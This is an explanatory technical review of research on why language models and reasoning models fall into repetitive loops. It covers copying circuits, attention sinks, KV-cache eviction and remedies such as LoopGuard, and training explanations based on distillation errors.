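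It is also unclear whether repetition neurons simply carry out what induction heads start. In Gemma-2B, induction heads are most common in layer 14 of 18 and repetition neurons in layer 18, so the heads could drive the neurons. The layers fit this explanation less well in the Pythia and Llama models. Both do contribute to copying, since *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that switching off both almost completely destroyed a model's ability to recognise patterns.

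### Loops that start without a copying circuit

Mahaut and Franzon questioned whether all loops work in the same way. They compared natural loops with loops made by pasting in two copies of the same passage. Both kinds produced identical text, so any difference between them had to be inside the model.

Besides starting with different levels of confidence, the two kinds of loop differed in two other ways in Pythia-1.4B.

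| | Pasted copies | Ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Active attention heads | A few, mainly from the second cycle | Many, from early on |
| Effect of random sampling once several cycles are in the context | Mostly the same text repeats | Repetition often continues, but with different text |

With pasted copies, some heads also counteracted the repetition, and their activity grew as the loop continued. These heads may be suppressing competing continuations, but Mahaut and Franzon are unsure.

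The last row of the table comes from a test with top-p sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to *p*, then draws one of them at random. Given the title of a pirated *Justice League* film, with *p* set to 1 so that any token was allowed, the model moved on to a different film and didn't loop. But the output was the same at *p* values of 0.2, 0.6 and 1 when the prompt was repeated copies of a similar *Mortal Kombat* title.

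A later version of the study tracked how the two kinds of repetition develop during training. The heads behind the pasted-copy loops specialised gradually. Natural repetition appeared early, without any clearly defined circuit, and the model attended disproportionately to tokens that carry little information. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the model falls back on natural repetition when it can't retrieve anything relevant from the context.

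A fallback of this kind could explain the puzzling result with GPT-2. Induction heads help a model use earlier text, so a model without them has less information to predict from and may fall back on repetition more often. Switching them off would then increase repetition even though it weakens copying.

The difference between natural loops and pasted copies may be smaller than it looks, because only the natural loops were preceded by their original text. Some of the extra head activity could have come from heads that were using that text, regardless of what caused the repetition. The smallest model, Pythia-70M, relied heavily on the same two heads in both conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, head activity settled down after several cycles, just as the probabilities converged.

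### Is there a single repetition circuit?

The evidence is against a single circuit causing all loops. It is plausible that models can start repeating for different reasons, and that copying mechanisms then contribute more as the copies accumulate. This would explain why natural and pasted loops grow more alike, and why most natural loops continue when repetition neurons are switched off at the onset.

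*Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics* (2026) studied prompts designed to cause endless repetition and found the strongest signs of it in layers 0 to 3, compared with layers 9 to 18 for harmless text. This was true of a text-only model, a reasoning model and one that also takes images. Damping all the attention output in an early layer worked better than damping single heads, so no particular head seems to be responsible at that depth. These layers come well before the final ones, where Hiraoka and Inui found most repetition neurons.

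Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) review much of this research in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*. They describe a coordinated system of attention heads, neurons and internal features that represent repetition, and they also reject the idea of a single faulty component. "Coordinated" may be too strong, since Mahaut and Franzon's results suggest that at least some of the mechanisms can work independently. If so, disabling one mechanism will stop only some loops.

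## Attention that narrows onto recent text, and clearing it from the cache

No single head or neuron seems to sustain every loop, so what the heads attend to may matter more than which heads they are. As a loop continues, repeated text makes up more and more of the context.

### What it means for attention to concentrate

An attention head computes its weights $\alpha_{t,i}$ and output $o_t$ at step *t* from its query $q_t$ and the cached keys $k_i$ and values $v_i$:

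$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \in S} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_t = \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{t,i}\, v_i$$

*S* is the set of positions in the cache and *d* is the length of the query vector. The weights add up to one, so more weight on some positions means less on the others. Attention is concentrated when a few positions have most of the weight. If the last 128 tokens of a 10,000-token context get 95% of the weight, each of them gets on average almost 1,500 times as much as an earlier token. The earlier text is still in the cache but barely affects the output.

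Concentrated attention can be useful, since a head that copies a name has to focus on that name. But heads also concentrate when no token is useful to them. The weights must still add up to one, and in almost every trained transformer the spare weight goes to the first position, which becomes an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average, and 83% in one layer. That token is usually just a marker for the start of the text.

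The first token suits this role because every later token can attend to it, while it can attend only to itself. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) suggests that sinks may help by keeping the representations of different tokens from becoming too similar. Models come to depend on sinks, and their output collapses when a system deletes the first few tokens from the cache to save memory.

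### The V-shaped pattern

Duan and colleagues found that when their two main reasoning models looped, attention plotted against position formed a V. It was high at the attention sink, low across the long middle of the context, and high again over the last 128 tokens.

Normal generation has the same pattern, and it usually works well because the next word depends heavily on the last few sentences. In a loop, though, the last 128 tokens are all repeated text. Duan and colleagues found that the repeated text drew more and more attention as the loop went on. They argue that this makes the model more confident in repeating it. The part of the context that might lead the model to write something different, such as the original question, is in the middle, which gets little attention.

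This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is observational. Duan and colleagues didn't change the attention weights to see whether the loop would end. Some of the increase is also expected just because repeated tokens fill more of the context.

A model in a loop doesn't always attend only to recent text. *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) tracked a model that got stuck while writing a chapter. Its attention to earlier chapters rose and fell in time with the repeated text, but the model stayed in the loop.

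*Beyond Transcription* (2025), a study of speech recognition, suggests that strong attention to recent output can be a symptom of a loop rather than its cause. The model used cross-attention for the audio and self-attention for the text it had already written. In one layer, the cross-attention signal faded as repetition set in, while the self-attention signal stayed high. Patching the cross-attention worked against the repetition, but intervening on self-attention did not. The fading attention to the audio seems to have triggered the loop. A text-only model has no separate cross-attention, but its attention to the prompt could fade in a similar way.

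### Why the same attention scores return

In *LoopGuard*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use measurements and a derivation to argue that narrowed attention drives the loop. (They are not the group that pasted repeated sentences into a model's context.)

The diversity of the generated text stayed high at first, then dropped sharply and never recovered. The drop came later in larger models. Plots of selected attention heads in layers 16 and 20 to 22 showed narrow bands of high attention on a short stretch of repeated text.

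The derivation concerns rotary position embeddings, which many current models use to keep track of word order. The model splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model compares a query with a key, only the difference between their angles matters. The score, before scaling, is therefore

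$$s_{t,i} = \sum_j \big(q_t^{(j)}\big)^{\top} R\big(\omega_j (t-i)\big)\, k_i^{(j)}$$

where *R* is a rotation and $\omega_j$ sets how fast pair *j* rotates. The positions *t* and *i* affect the rotation only through the distance between them.

Now suppose that the text repeats every *P* tokens, and that each query and key is almost the same as the one a cycle earlier. The distances are the same too, so

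$$s_{t,i} \approx s_{t-P,\,i-P}$$

If *P* is 10, the score between tokens 500 and 480 is about the same as the score between tokens 490 and 470. The head then gives similar weights to similar values and produces a similar output, which makes the same next token likely again.

The derivation explains how a loop can persist but not how one starts, because it assumes that the queries and keys already repeat. That assumption is reasonable deep in a loop, where Duan and colleagues found that hidden states were almost identical from one cycle to the next. A further argument that the loop is stable assumes that small disturbances shrink with each cycle, but Xu, Wu and colleagues didn't measure whether they do.

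GPT-2 loops readily without rotary embeddings, so they can't be necessary for loops. The attention maps don't clearly support the derivation either. Their bands are vertical, which in the usual layout means that successive tokens attend to the same fixed positions. The derivation describes attention that moves forward with the text, which would make diagonal bands. Both could happen in one loop, but the maps show only attention to fixed positions.

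Xu, Wu and colleagues also blame reusing the KV cache. A complete cache adds no information, so reusing it can matter only once the system discards parts of it.

Systems remove tokens from the cache because it grows with every token and can fill a computer's memory. H2O, a common eviction policy, keeps the tokens that have received the most attention in total. Another, StreamingLLM, keeps the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Xu, Wu and colleagues argue that policies like H2O make loops worse by keeping repeated tokens, which attract attention, and discarding more varied text, so the attention heads have even less other text to attend to.

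### Deleting the repeated text

Their remedy, LoopGuard, removes the repetition from the cache while the model is running. It works in four steps.

1. **Look for warning signs.** LoopGuard checks whether fewer than 20% of the last 256 tokens are distinct, whether that text compresses to less than 12% of its size, and whether the model's top choice has had a probability above 0.9 for at least six tokens in a row. Two of these three signals count as a warning.
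2. **Check that the repetition persists.** Either the text must have contained almost nothing new for four steps in a row, or its ending must match the text just before it. This prevents a brief, legitimate repetition from setting off the next step.
3. **Prune the cache.** LoopGuard keeps the first 32 tokens, an evenly spaced sample of the older text, and a sample of the recent text without the repeated blocks. It deletes all other keys and values in every layer.
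4. **Wait and try harder.** After a pause of 32 tokens, it can act again. If the loop soon returns, it keeps less of the recent text.

Keeping the first 32 tokens preserves the attention sink as well as the start of the instructions. LoopGuard never acts in the first 64 tokens of a response. Monitoring takes little compute compared with running the model, and pruning needs no extra pass through the network.

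The repeated text stays in the output, but the model can no longer attend to it. The repetition may still influence the model, because the recent entries left in the cache were computed while the model could attend to it. That might be why one intervention was rarely enough. Most runs in the tests needed three to five, usually between tokens 800 and 1,300.

### How well it worked

Xu, Wu and colleagues built LoopBench, a benchmark of prompts designed to cause loops. It is unrelated to the reasoning benchmark of the same name by Duan and colleagues. In one part, 300 prompts ask the model to list every person, place and organisation in a long news text as data records. Given a transcript about a Chinese balloon over the United States, a model with a full cache started with the Pentagon, drifted into listing government departments and ended up repeating the record for the U.S. Air Force Academy.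 In the other part, 200 prompts tell the model to interpret a story, correct itself, expand on the result and repeat.

They tested two small models with greedy decoding and a limit of 2,500 tokens. The eviction policies and LoopGuard could keep 1,024 tokens in the cache. The table shows how many runs ended in loops.

| Task and model | Full cache | StreamingLLM | H2O | LoopGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
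| Data records, Qwen3-1.7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Data records, Llama-3.2-1B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Repeated interpretation, Qwen3-1.7B | 93.5% | 97.2% | 99.8% | 2.7% |
| Repeated interpretation, Llama-3.2-1B | 94.7% | 98.4% | 100% | 2.3% |

LoopGuard's effect is far too large to be due to chance. It is also better causal evidence than the attention maps, because most loops ended once the model could no longer attend to the repeated text.

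The timing of the pruning mattered. A version that pruned continually still looped in 79.8% of runs, even though it intervened 12.5 times per run on average. A version triggered only by the model's confidence looped in 35.4% of runs, compared with 1.3% for the full method. But no version deleted the same number of random tokens at the same moments, so it isn't certain that the improvement came specifically from removing the repetition.

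The evidence against H2O is weaker. Its loop rates are the highest, but nearly every run looped even without eviction, so a policy could raise the rate only slightly. StreamingLLM, which ignores attention scores, also did slightly worse than the full cache.

The scoring favours LoopGuard somewhat. A repetitive run counts as a loop only if it reaches at least 2,480 tokens. LoopGuard also monitors two of the measures used in the scoring, with the same thresholds. In the second task, the model is told to keep repeating a procedure, so stopping after about 1,400 tokens isn't obviously a success.

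The results also don't show whether the answers were good. The news prompts average 3,853 tokens, so pruning to 1,024 tokens removes the model's direct access to most of the article. Xu, Wu and colleagues report more varied text and shorter outputs, but not how many of the listed names were correct.

LoopGuard was also tested for accuracy on 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. It scored 53.61, compared with 50.49 for the full cache, 33.73 for H2O and 21.05 for StreamingLLM. LoopGuard did no harm there, but its gain over the full cache is hard to explain, because answers to such questions are usually a few words long and LoopGuard can't act before token 64.

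Xu, Wu and colleagues ran each of their 200 prompts three times, and all three outputs for a prompt were identical, so every loop rate should be a multiple of 0.5%. But they report rates such as 2.7% and 99.8%, so they must have counted loops in some other way.

All these tests used greedy decoding, so the model couldn't escape a loop by randomly sampling a different token. They also used models with fewer than two billion parameters and prompts chosen because they cause loops. The results therefore don't show how often LoopGuard would help, or interfere, in ordinary use. By design, LoopGuard misses loops whose wording keeps changing.

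### Do eviction policies cause loops in ordinary work?

Kolawole and Smith (2026), in *EpiKV*, provide a fairer test of eviction. They gave two reasoning models 495 competition maths problems and counted wrong answers separately from runs that hit the 8,192-token limit without answering. Most of the unanswered runs were loops, and most of those they reran with twice the limit hit the new limit too.

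The table shows the results with a 1,024-token cache. The RaaS policy favours tokens the model has attended to recently. EpiKV, Kolawole and Smith's own method, compares the queries of the last eight tokens with the cached keys.

| Eviction policy | Llama-8B: no answer | Llama-8B: wrong | Qwen-7B: no answer | Qwen-7B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 60 | 55 | 49 |
| H2O | 97 | 68 | 124 | 48 |
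| RaaS | 87 | 62 | 99 | 50 |
| EpiKV | 91 | 56 | 73 | 50 |
| EpiKV without recent queries | 122 | 60 | 93 | 52 |

Eviction mostly increased the number of runs that never finished and hardly changed the number of wrong answers. One model had to find the smallest multiple of 30 written with only the digits 0 and 2. Without the recent queries, it found 2220, wrote "which is 2220" 279 times, and then filled the rest of its output with the digit 2. With the recent queries, it checked the answer and stopped.

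These results only partly support Xu, Wu and colleagues. H2O more than doubled the number of unfinished runs in the Qwen model, but EpiKV, which also keeps tokens that the model attends to, reduced looping compared with the version that ignored recent queries. So attention isn't always a bad guide to what to keep. Recent queries may attend to the steps the model needs to finish its answer until a loop starts, and then mostly to the repeated text.

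H2O's results also depend on how the system numbers the tokens that remain in the cache. With a 512-token cache, all 100 test runs looped when the remaining tokens were renumbered consecutively, while 38 hit the limit when the tokens kept their original positions. Renumbering changes the distances between tokens, which rotary embeddings depend on. Xu, Wu and colleagues don't say which method they used, so some of H2O's poor performance in their tests may come from the numbering.

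The size of the cached values may also matter. Chang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Aware Stochastic KV Cache Eviction for Reasoning Models*, evicted the largest values from Qwen3-4B's cache. Accuracy on school maths problems fell to 14.3%, about 39 points lower than with random eviction, and the model tended to get stuck in endless self-reflection. Protecting those values and making eviction partly random both helped. But when Kolawole and Smith protected large values, neither looping nor accuracy changed.

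A policy that always avoids near-duplicates might seem a simple way to prevent loops. R-KV does this by scoring each token as

$$s_i = \lambda \bar{\alpha}_i - (1-\lambda)\, r_i$$

where $\bar{\alpha}_i$ is the average attention from recent queries, $r_i$ measures how similar the token's key is to the others in the cache, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Yet *SkipKV* (2025) found that reasoning models wrote more with R-KV than with a full cache. The policy often left only fragments of a correct answer, so the model derived or checked it again. Aggressive eviction can also have the opposite effect. *KV-Rescue* (2026) describes models that produced streams of unrelated symbols instead of loops.

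### When repetition makes a model stop repeating

Strong attention to repeated tokens doesn't always sustain a loop. Yona and colleagues studied models that drifted away from a word they were supposed to repeat. Too many copies of the word looked like the start of a text, which interfered with the mechanism behind attention sinks.

In that mechanism, the first attention layer marks the first token, and then one or two neurons in an early feed-forward layer respond to the mark by adding very large values to that token's residual stream. These values make later layers attend to the token.

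In Llama 2, the first layer identifies the first token indirectly, by detecting a token with no others before it. The layer's heads tend to attend to tokens other than the current one, but the first token can attend only to itself.

A long run of identical tokens looks the same to this layer. Copies of one word have the same value vector there, so their weighted average is that same vector, whatever the weights. Any different text before them matters less as the copies accumulate. If every position gets equal weight, ten earlier tokens have only about 2% of the total after 500 copies. Yona and colleagues proved that the model's internal representation of the last copy approaches that of the word on its own.

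The neurons then respond to the copies as they do to the first token, turning them into false sinks. Normal sinks absorb spare attention and contribute little content, so the false ones probably draw attention from the information the model needs to continue. When Yona and colleagues switched off the neurons, the unusually large values shrank at both the real first token and the copies.

Their patch keeps the sink neuron at its ordinary level everywhere except at the first token. The first token remains a sink, no new sinks form, and in their examples the model kept repeating the word as asked. The patch had only small side effects on five standard benchmarks. Llama 2's scores changed by less than one point, while Mistral's fell on all five, by 0.48 to 1.11 points.

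The explanation is incomplete. Some words never produced false sinks in Llama 2, and the other models had similar neurons, but their first layers worked differently. The number of copies needed also ranged from several hundred to several thousand.

The proof covers only copies of a single token. In a repeated sentence, each token has different tokens around it, so the average doesn't reduce to one value. That may be why OvisOCR2 never drifted away from the fox sentence.

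A model that escapes one repetition can still fall into another. In one of Yona and colleagues' examples, the original Llama model stopped repeating a word and began to describe the United States in the nineteenth century, but then began repeating two sentences about industrialisation and social change.

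## Why reasoning models start to loop

Attention and copying can keep a text repeating once it has started, but something else has to cause the first repetition. This often happens when a reasoning model reaches a step it can't take. Pipis and colleagues trace this to what models fail to learn in training, while Duan and colleagues examine what happens within a response just before it loops.

### Students that loop more than their teachers

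Many small reasoning models come from distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model on reasoning written by a larger "teacher". Pipis and colleagues tested both students and teachers on the 2024 and 2025 problems of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. They drew 20 samples for each setting, with up to 30,000 tokens per response and no repetition penalty. They counted a response as looping if the same 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times, a deliberately high threshold. When they lowered it to 10 appearances of the same 10 tokens, nearly all the extra cases they checked were false alarms, such as a response that kept reusing one algebraic expression.

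| Model | Responses that looped under greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of OpenThinker3 | 4% |

A student model that learned perfectly would give every token the same probability as its teacher. Under greedy decoding, it would write the same text and loop just as rarely. OpenThinker3-1.5B loops about seven times as often as its teacher, QwQ-32B, so most of its loops must come from differences between its probabilities and the teacher's. Pipis and colleagues call these differences errors in learning.

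A study of another task makes it less likely that the student picked up its loops from repetitive training examples. In *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts*, Liu, Bahja and Lee (2026) trained three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters to write out their reasoning before reviewing long stories on 14 criteria. The models left between 9% and 14% of the reviews unfinished, and 88.6% of these unfinished reviews contained loops. Yet only 4 of the 237,271 training examples were as repetitive as the typical unfinished review.

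Harder problems cause more loops. For each model, Pipis and colleagues picked the five AIME problems it solved most often and the five it solved least often, and almost every model looped much more on the hard ones. The exceptions were two Phi-4 reasoning models from Microsoft, which often found the answer and then got stuck writing it out, repeating sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text." They reached that point more often on easy problems.

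The obstacle also seems to depend more on the task than on the model family. About 96% of the loops that Liu and colleagues found occurred on three criteria that require the model to list things, most often the one on narrative pacing. When Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-8B both looped on the same story, they got stuck on the same criterion 90% of the time, compared with the 58% expected from their overall rates.

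The instruction-tuned versions of Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Math barely looped on AIME, while the reasoning models related to them looped a lot. Ordinary chat models find these problems hard too, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Unlike chat models, reasoning models have learned to go back over their work.

### An easy step back and a hard step forward

Written-out reasoning contains many steps that return to an earlier point, such as restating the problem or starting again. Pipis and colleagues call these cyclic actions and call steps towards the answer progress-making actions, where an action is a short stretch of tokens that carries out one logical step. Their first mechanism for looping, risk aversion, arises when the cyclic action is easy to learn and the progress-making one is hard.

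A short proof shows how this can happen. Suppose that there are *n* equally common situations, each with its own correct action $a_i$. In the training text, the correct action follows with probability $1-p$, and the same easy action $a_0$ follows with probability *p*. The student can't tell the situations apart, so it has to use one set of probabilities $q_0, q_1, \dots, q_n$ in all of them. Its average training loss is

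$$\ell = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

Since the probabilities must add up to one, the loss is lowest when

$$q_0 = p, \qquad q_i = \frac{1-p}{n}$$

The easy action is equally common in every situation, so the student learns its true frequency. Each hard action is correct in only one situation out of *n*, so its probability shrinks by a factor of *n*.

With *p* = 0.3 and five hard actions, the step back gets 0.3 and each step forward gets 0.7/5 = 0.14. The student still assigns a total probability of 70% to moving forward, as in the training text. But greedy decoding compares single actions, so it picks the step back. The same would happen with three indistinguishable options, because each would get about 0.7/3 = 0.23.

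The student in this proof does not use its context, whereas a transformer could in principle detect from its context that it has already gone back, and then take a different step. Pipis and colleagues therefore trained a transformer with 85 million parameters on a small artificial task. The task uses a graph in which a start node leads to a central root node. Five paths branch out from the root, and one of them ends at the goal. The prompt lists all the connections and names the start and the goal, and the model has to write out a walk between them.

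In the training walks, each move goes towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. Jumping back only requires copying the name of the start node. Most forward moves are easy too, because only one connection leads onward. At the root, though, the model has to work out in advance which of five connections leads to the goal.

The transformer behaved much like the student in the proof. Under greedy decoding, it often alternated between the start and the root, and it reached the goal in only 5.48% of tests. Picking a path at random and sticking to it would have succeeded 20% of the time. (Pipis and colleagues retrained their small models in October 2026 to correct a padding error. Some figures changed, but the main conclusions did not.)

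With shorter paths, the 12-layer model learned the right choice at the root and never looped under greedy decoding. Smaller models still looped on short paths. A two-layer model went from the root back to the start an average of 10.35 times per test, and a one-layer model did so 52.96 times. This may be why smaller models in the same family loop more on AIME.

A real response shows a similar gap between student and teacher. On the problem about sorting letters into two-letter words, Pipis and colleagues cut off the reasoning of the student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, where its final loop began. They then had both the student and its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue from there. Under greedy decoding, all five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's did. They also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and had GPT-5 check them for insights needed to solve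 the problem. GPT-5 found at least one such insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and 1 of the student's.

So the student gave the useful steps much less probability than its teacher did. The test can't show whether the student had divided that probability among steps it couldn't tell apart, as in the proof, or had never learned the useful steps.

### Returning to the same wrong path

The second mechanism can cause loops even when no step is hard. Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks so that each one took one of the five paths at random, followed it to the end, and went back to the start if the goal wasn't there. A model that learned perfectly from these walks would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were typically off by about 0.05.

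These small errors persisted, and the model ranked the same path first on 80% of consecutive visits to the root. Pipis and colleagues call this a bias towards temporally correlated errors. Greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked path, however small its lead, so the model visited its favoured path 11.84 times per test on average and reached the goal in only 44% of tests. If the errors had changed at random between visits, the model would have tried a random path each time and soon found the goal.

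Self-reinforcement could also explain the result, since each trip down a path leaves another example of it in the context. Pipis and colleagues argue that it isn't the full explanation, because the path ranked second also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, although greedy decoding didn't choose it. This argument is suggestive but not decisive, because the model may have taken the path now ranked second earlier in the same walk.

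A small change to the training data removed the loops. The new walks gave each path already tried a probability 0.1 lower than before and shared the difference among the untried paths. A model trained on these walks reached the goal every time under greedy decoding and never tried a path twice.

Difficulty can make a model favour the path that has just failed. Another version had ten paths. The training walks took the correct one with probability 0.5 and four of the wrong ones with probability 0.125 each. At first, the model can't tell the ten paths apart. After one wrong turn, it can recognise the path it has just tried, and it has learned that the training walks take such a path again 12.5% of the time. It has to spread the other 87.5% over the nine paths that still look alike, which gives each only 9.7%, so the failed path becomes the most probable choice. Under greedy decoding, the model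 reached the goal in 15% of tests.

OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar on the problem about numbers divisible by 22, repeatedly making the same mistake and reaching the same contradiction. Pipis and colleagues cut its response at the first contradiction and had both the model and its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue from there. The teacher found and repaired the mistake in all five of its continuations, while the student repeated the loop two or three more times before identifying the mistake. When they sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7, the teacher escaped the contradiction in all 50 and the student in 19.

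Returning to a rejected step appears to be common when a model fails. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) examined failed responses to AIME 2025 problems. Under greedy decoding, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B repeatedly resumed from a step it had already ruled out in 83% of its failed responses, compared with 48% under top-p sampling. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figures were 52% and 38%.

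### What a higher temperature leaves unrepaired

Raising the temperature reduces looping under both mechanisms because the model sometimes samples an option other than the most likely one. How much this helps depends on the size of the errors in learning.

When the five paths were equally likely in training, the errors were small. At a temperature of 1, the model reached the goal about 99% of the time, and its walks averaged 29.56 nodes, close to the teacher's 29.92.

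The errors were much larger in the task with a hard choice at the root. In the basic version, a higher temperature broke the loops but raised accuracy only to about chance. The training walks included no wrong turns, so the model had learned to return to whichever path it had picked first. Pipis and colleagues added some wrong turns to the training walks. At a temperature of 1, the new model reached the goal 72% of the time, compared with almost never under greedy decoding, but it needed 67.4 nodes on average, while a perfect student would have needed 24.6. The model still couldn't identify the right path, so it wandered until it found it by chance.

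Real models showed the same pattern, and smaller models wrote longer chains of reasoning than larger models or their own teachers did. Pipis and colleagues conclude that raising the temperature is a reasonable fix when the errors are small but only a stopgap when they are large.

Results from Liquid AI suggest that avoiding loops is also the main reason higher temperatures seem to help small reasoning models solve problems. The company tested an early version of its own LFM2.5-2.6B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B before and after retraining that removed almost all their loops. Before the retraining, LFM2.5-2.6B scored better at temperatures where it looped less. Afterwards, both models did best close to greedy decoding and got worse near a temperature of 1.

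### Problems that bring on loops

AIME problems make some models loop, but Duan and colleagues wanted problems that would do it reliably. Their benchmark, LoopBench, has 700 problems of seven types, with 100 of each. Three types are long calculations, such as working out 1 ÷ 13,631 to 350 decimal places. The other four require the model to keep track of many steps. In one puzzle, 30 people stand in a circle and each makes a claim about how many of the next three are lying. The model is instructed to write out every step.

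Duan and colleagues distinguish numerical loops, in which a string of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens in total, from statement loops, in which one or more sentences repeat. The table shows some of their results for models from 2025 and earlier. The open models ran at a temperature of 0.6 with a mild repetition penalty, and the closed models ran with their default settings.

| Model | Type | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
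|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Open, reasoning | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Open, reasoning | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Open, reasoning | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Open, reasoning | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Open, base | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Open, instruction-tuned | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | Closed, reasoning | 15.0% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed, reasoning | 5.0% | 0.3% |
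| Claude Opus 4.1 | Closed, reasoning | 4.4% | 0.3% |

Every type of model produced numerical loops, but statement loops occurred mostly in open reasoning models. Duan and colleagues chose the tasks to cause loops, so the loop rates are far higher than in ordinary use. With the same settings, no model looped on more than 10% of the AIME 2025 problems.

Some of the numerical loops may be correct answers. Duan and colleagues chose the 500-token threshold, reasoning that no problem needs more than 500 digits. But one of their sample problems asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so the correct answer ends in 700 zeros, and a model that uses one token per digit would exceed the threshold by writing it out.

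The same example suggests that real numerical loops start when a calculation produces a long run of identical digits, which fills the recent context until the model can't stop repeating them. This doesn't require a difficult step, which may be why base models loop on these tasks as often as reasoning models do.

The two kinds of loop also respond differently to temperature. When the temperature rose from 0.1 to 1, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's rate of statement loops fell from 61.4% to 3.9%, while its rate of numerical loops only halved, from 30.6% to 14.9%. Phi-4-reasoning's rate of numerical loops rose from 19.7% to 38.9%. Duan and colleagues also let the models choose from more tokens at higher temperatures, so temperature may not account for all of the change.

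### From an impasse to repeated words

Statement loops usually begin at an impasse. The model can't find a solution and tries again, often after stating that it is stuck. Words such as "But" and "Wait" become more frequent at this point. Duan and colleagues compared 50 looping responses with 50 normal ones and found that the share of attention on these words also peaked just before the repetition began. They conclude that this attention leads the model into the loop.

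The words could equally be a symptom of being stuck. A stuck model writes "Wait" more often, and the more often a word appears, the more attention it is likely to get in total. Two later results also suggest that particular words matter less than the model being stuck. Liquid AI found that "the" was the most common token to open a loop in LFM2.5-2.6B, at 11.4% of loops, while "Wait" and "But" opened about 2.5% each. When Liu and colleagues banned a hedging phrase that often appeared in the loops they studied, the number of looping reviews fell only from 29 to 26 out of 200, which could easily be chance.

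Duan and colleagues sorted sentences into 200 groups by their hidden states and found that the sentences circle through a few of these groups before the wording repeats. This shows that the model keeps reconsidering, but not necessarily that it keeps returning to the same argument. One group contained "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem", which share an attitude more than a step of reasoning. Pipis and colleagues reproduce a response to the letters problem that is more direct evidence, because the model kept rewording a single fact before it repeated any sentence exactly.

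A loop is fairly easy to leave at first. Liu and colleagues looked at the token the model was least certain about in each cycle. At the start of a loop, the model's top choice for that token had a typical probability of 0.39, and 23 of 29 looping responses had a real alternative somewhere in the cycle. Later, the typical probability was 0.92, and none of the 28 responses they could still compare had a real alternative.

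### How the two accounts fit together

The two accounts mostly describe different stages. Errors in learning explain why a model has no good next step at some points, and this appears in a response as an impasse. The high entropy that Duan and colleagues measured before statement loops also follows from the numbers in the proof. In the training text, the choice at the root has two likely outcomes, with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and an entropy of 0.88 bits. For the student, the same choice has one option at 0.3, which is to step back, and five at 0.14, which gives 2.51 bits. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely option, so a very uncertain model can still step back every time.

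They do disagree about the role of model size. Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and either size or distillation, and concluded that looping comes from how models generate text rather than from limited capacity. But their totals combine two opposite trends. From Qwen3-8B to the 14B and 32B versions, statement loops fell from 10.4% to 5.4% and 4.3%, while numerical loops rose from 18.9% to 22.0% and 26.4%. Statement loops also became less common as the distilled Qwen models got larger. Their data on loops in reasoning therefore broadly agree with those of Pipis and colleagues.

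Distillation doesn't always cause looping. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B is a distilled model, but only 6.3% of its responses contained statement loops, a smaller share than for the ordinary Qwen3-8B. Looping probably depends on how much a student model fails to learn from its teacher, which can vary a lot between models of the same size.

Newer models still loop. When Liquid AI tested Qwen3.5-4B in July 2026, it looped in 22.9% of its responses with greedy decoding. *Jais 3* (2026), a November report on six Arabic-centred models, describes a training stage specifically to prevent loops. The developers applied it to every model, from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, so they evidently didn't rely on size alone.

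A reasoning model can get stuck without ever repeating itself verbatim. In some of the Gemma 4 runs that Lazaridis and colleagues describe, the model only kept rephrasing its doubts. In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat this excessive reflection as a separate state from verbatim looping. They tested five reasoning models, including the recent Qwen3.6-27B. In responses that ended in verbatim loops, attention at first resembled that in normal answers, then shifted towards recent text. In responses with excessive reflection, attention was unusual early on and stayed that way.

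That could mean endless reconsidering is a separate failure and not just an early stage of a loop. However, Zhang and colleagues used different adversarial prompts to produce the two states, so the prompts may account for some of the difference.

Once a response becomes a verbatim loop, self-reinforcement replaces the original difficulty as the cause of the repetition. In the artificial task, the model kept jumping back to the start while its probability of doing so stayed near 0.3, so a loop can begin and continue without the model becoming more confident. Pipis and colleagues then replaced one in a thousand training examples with a walk that only looped. The new model began the same way, but its probability of jumping back rose towards 1 the longer it looped. If so little repetitive text has this effect in real models too, ordinary training data could easily contain enough.

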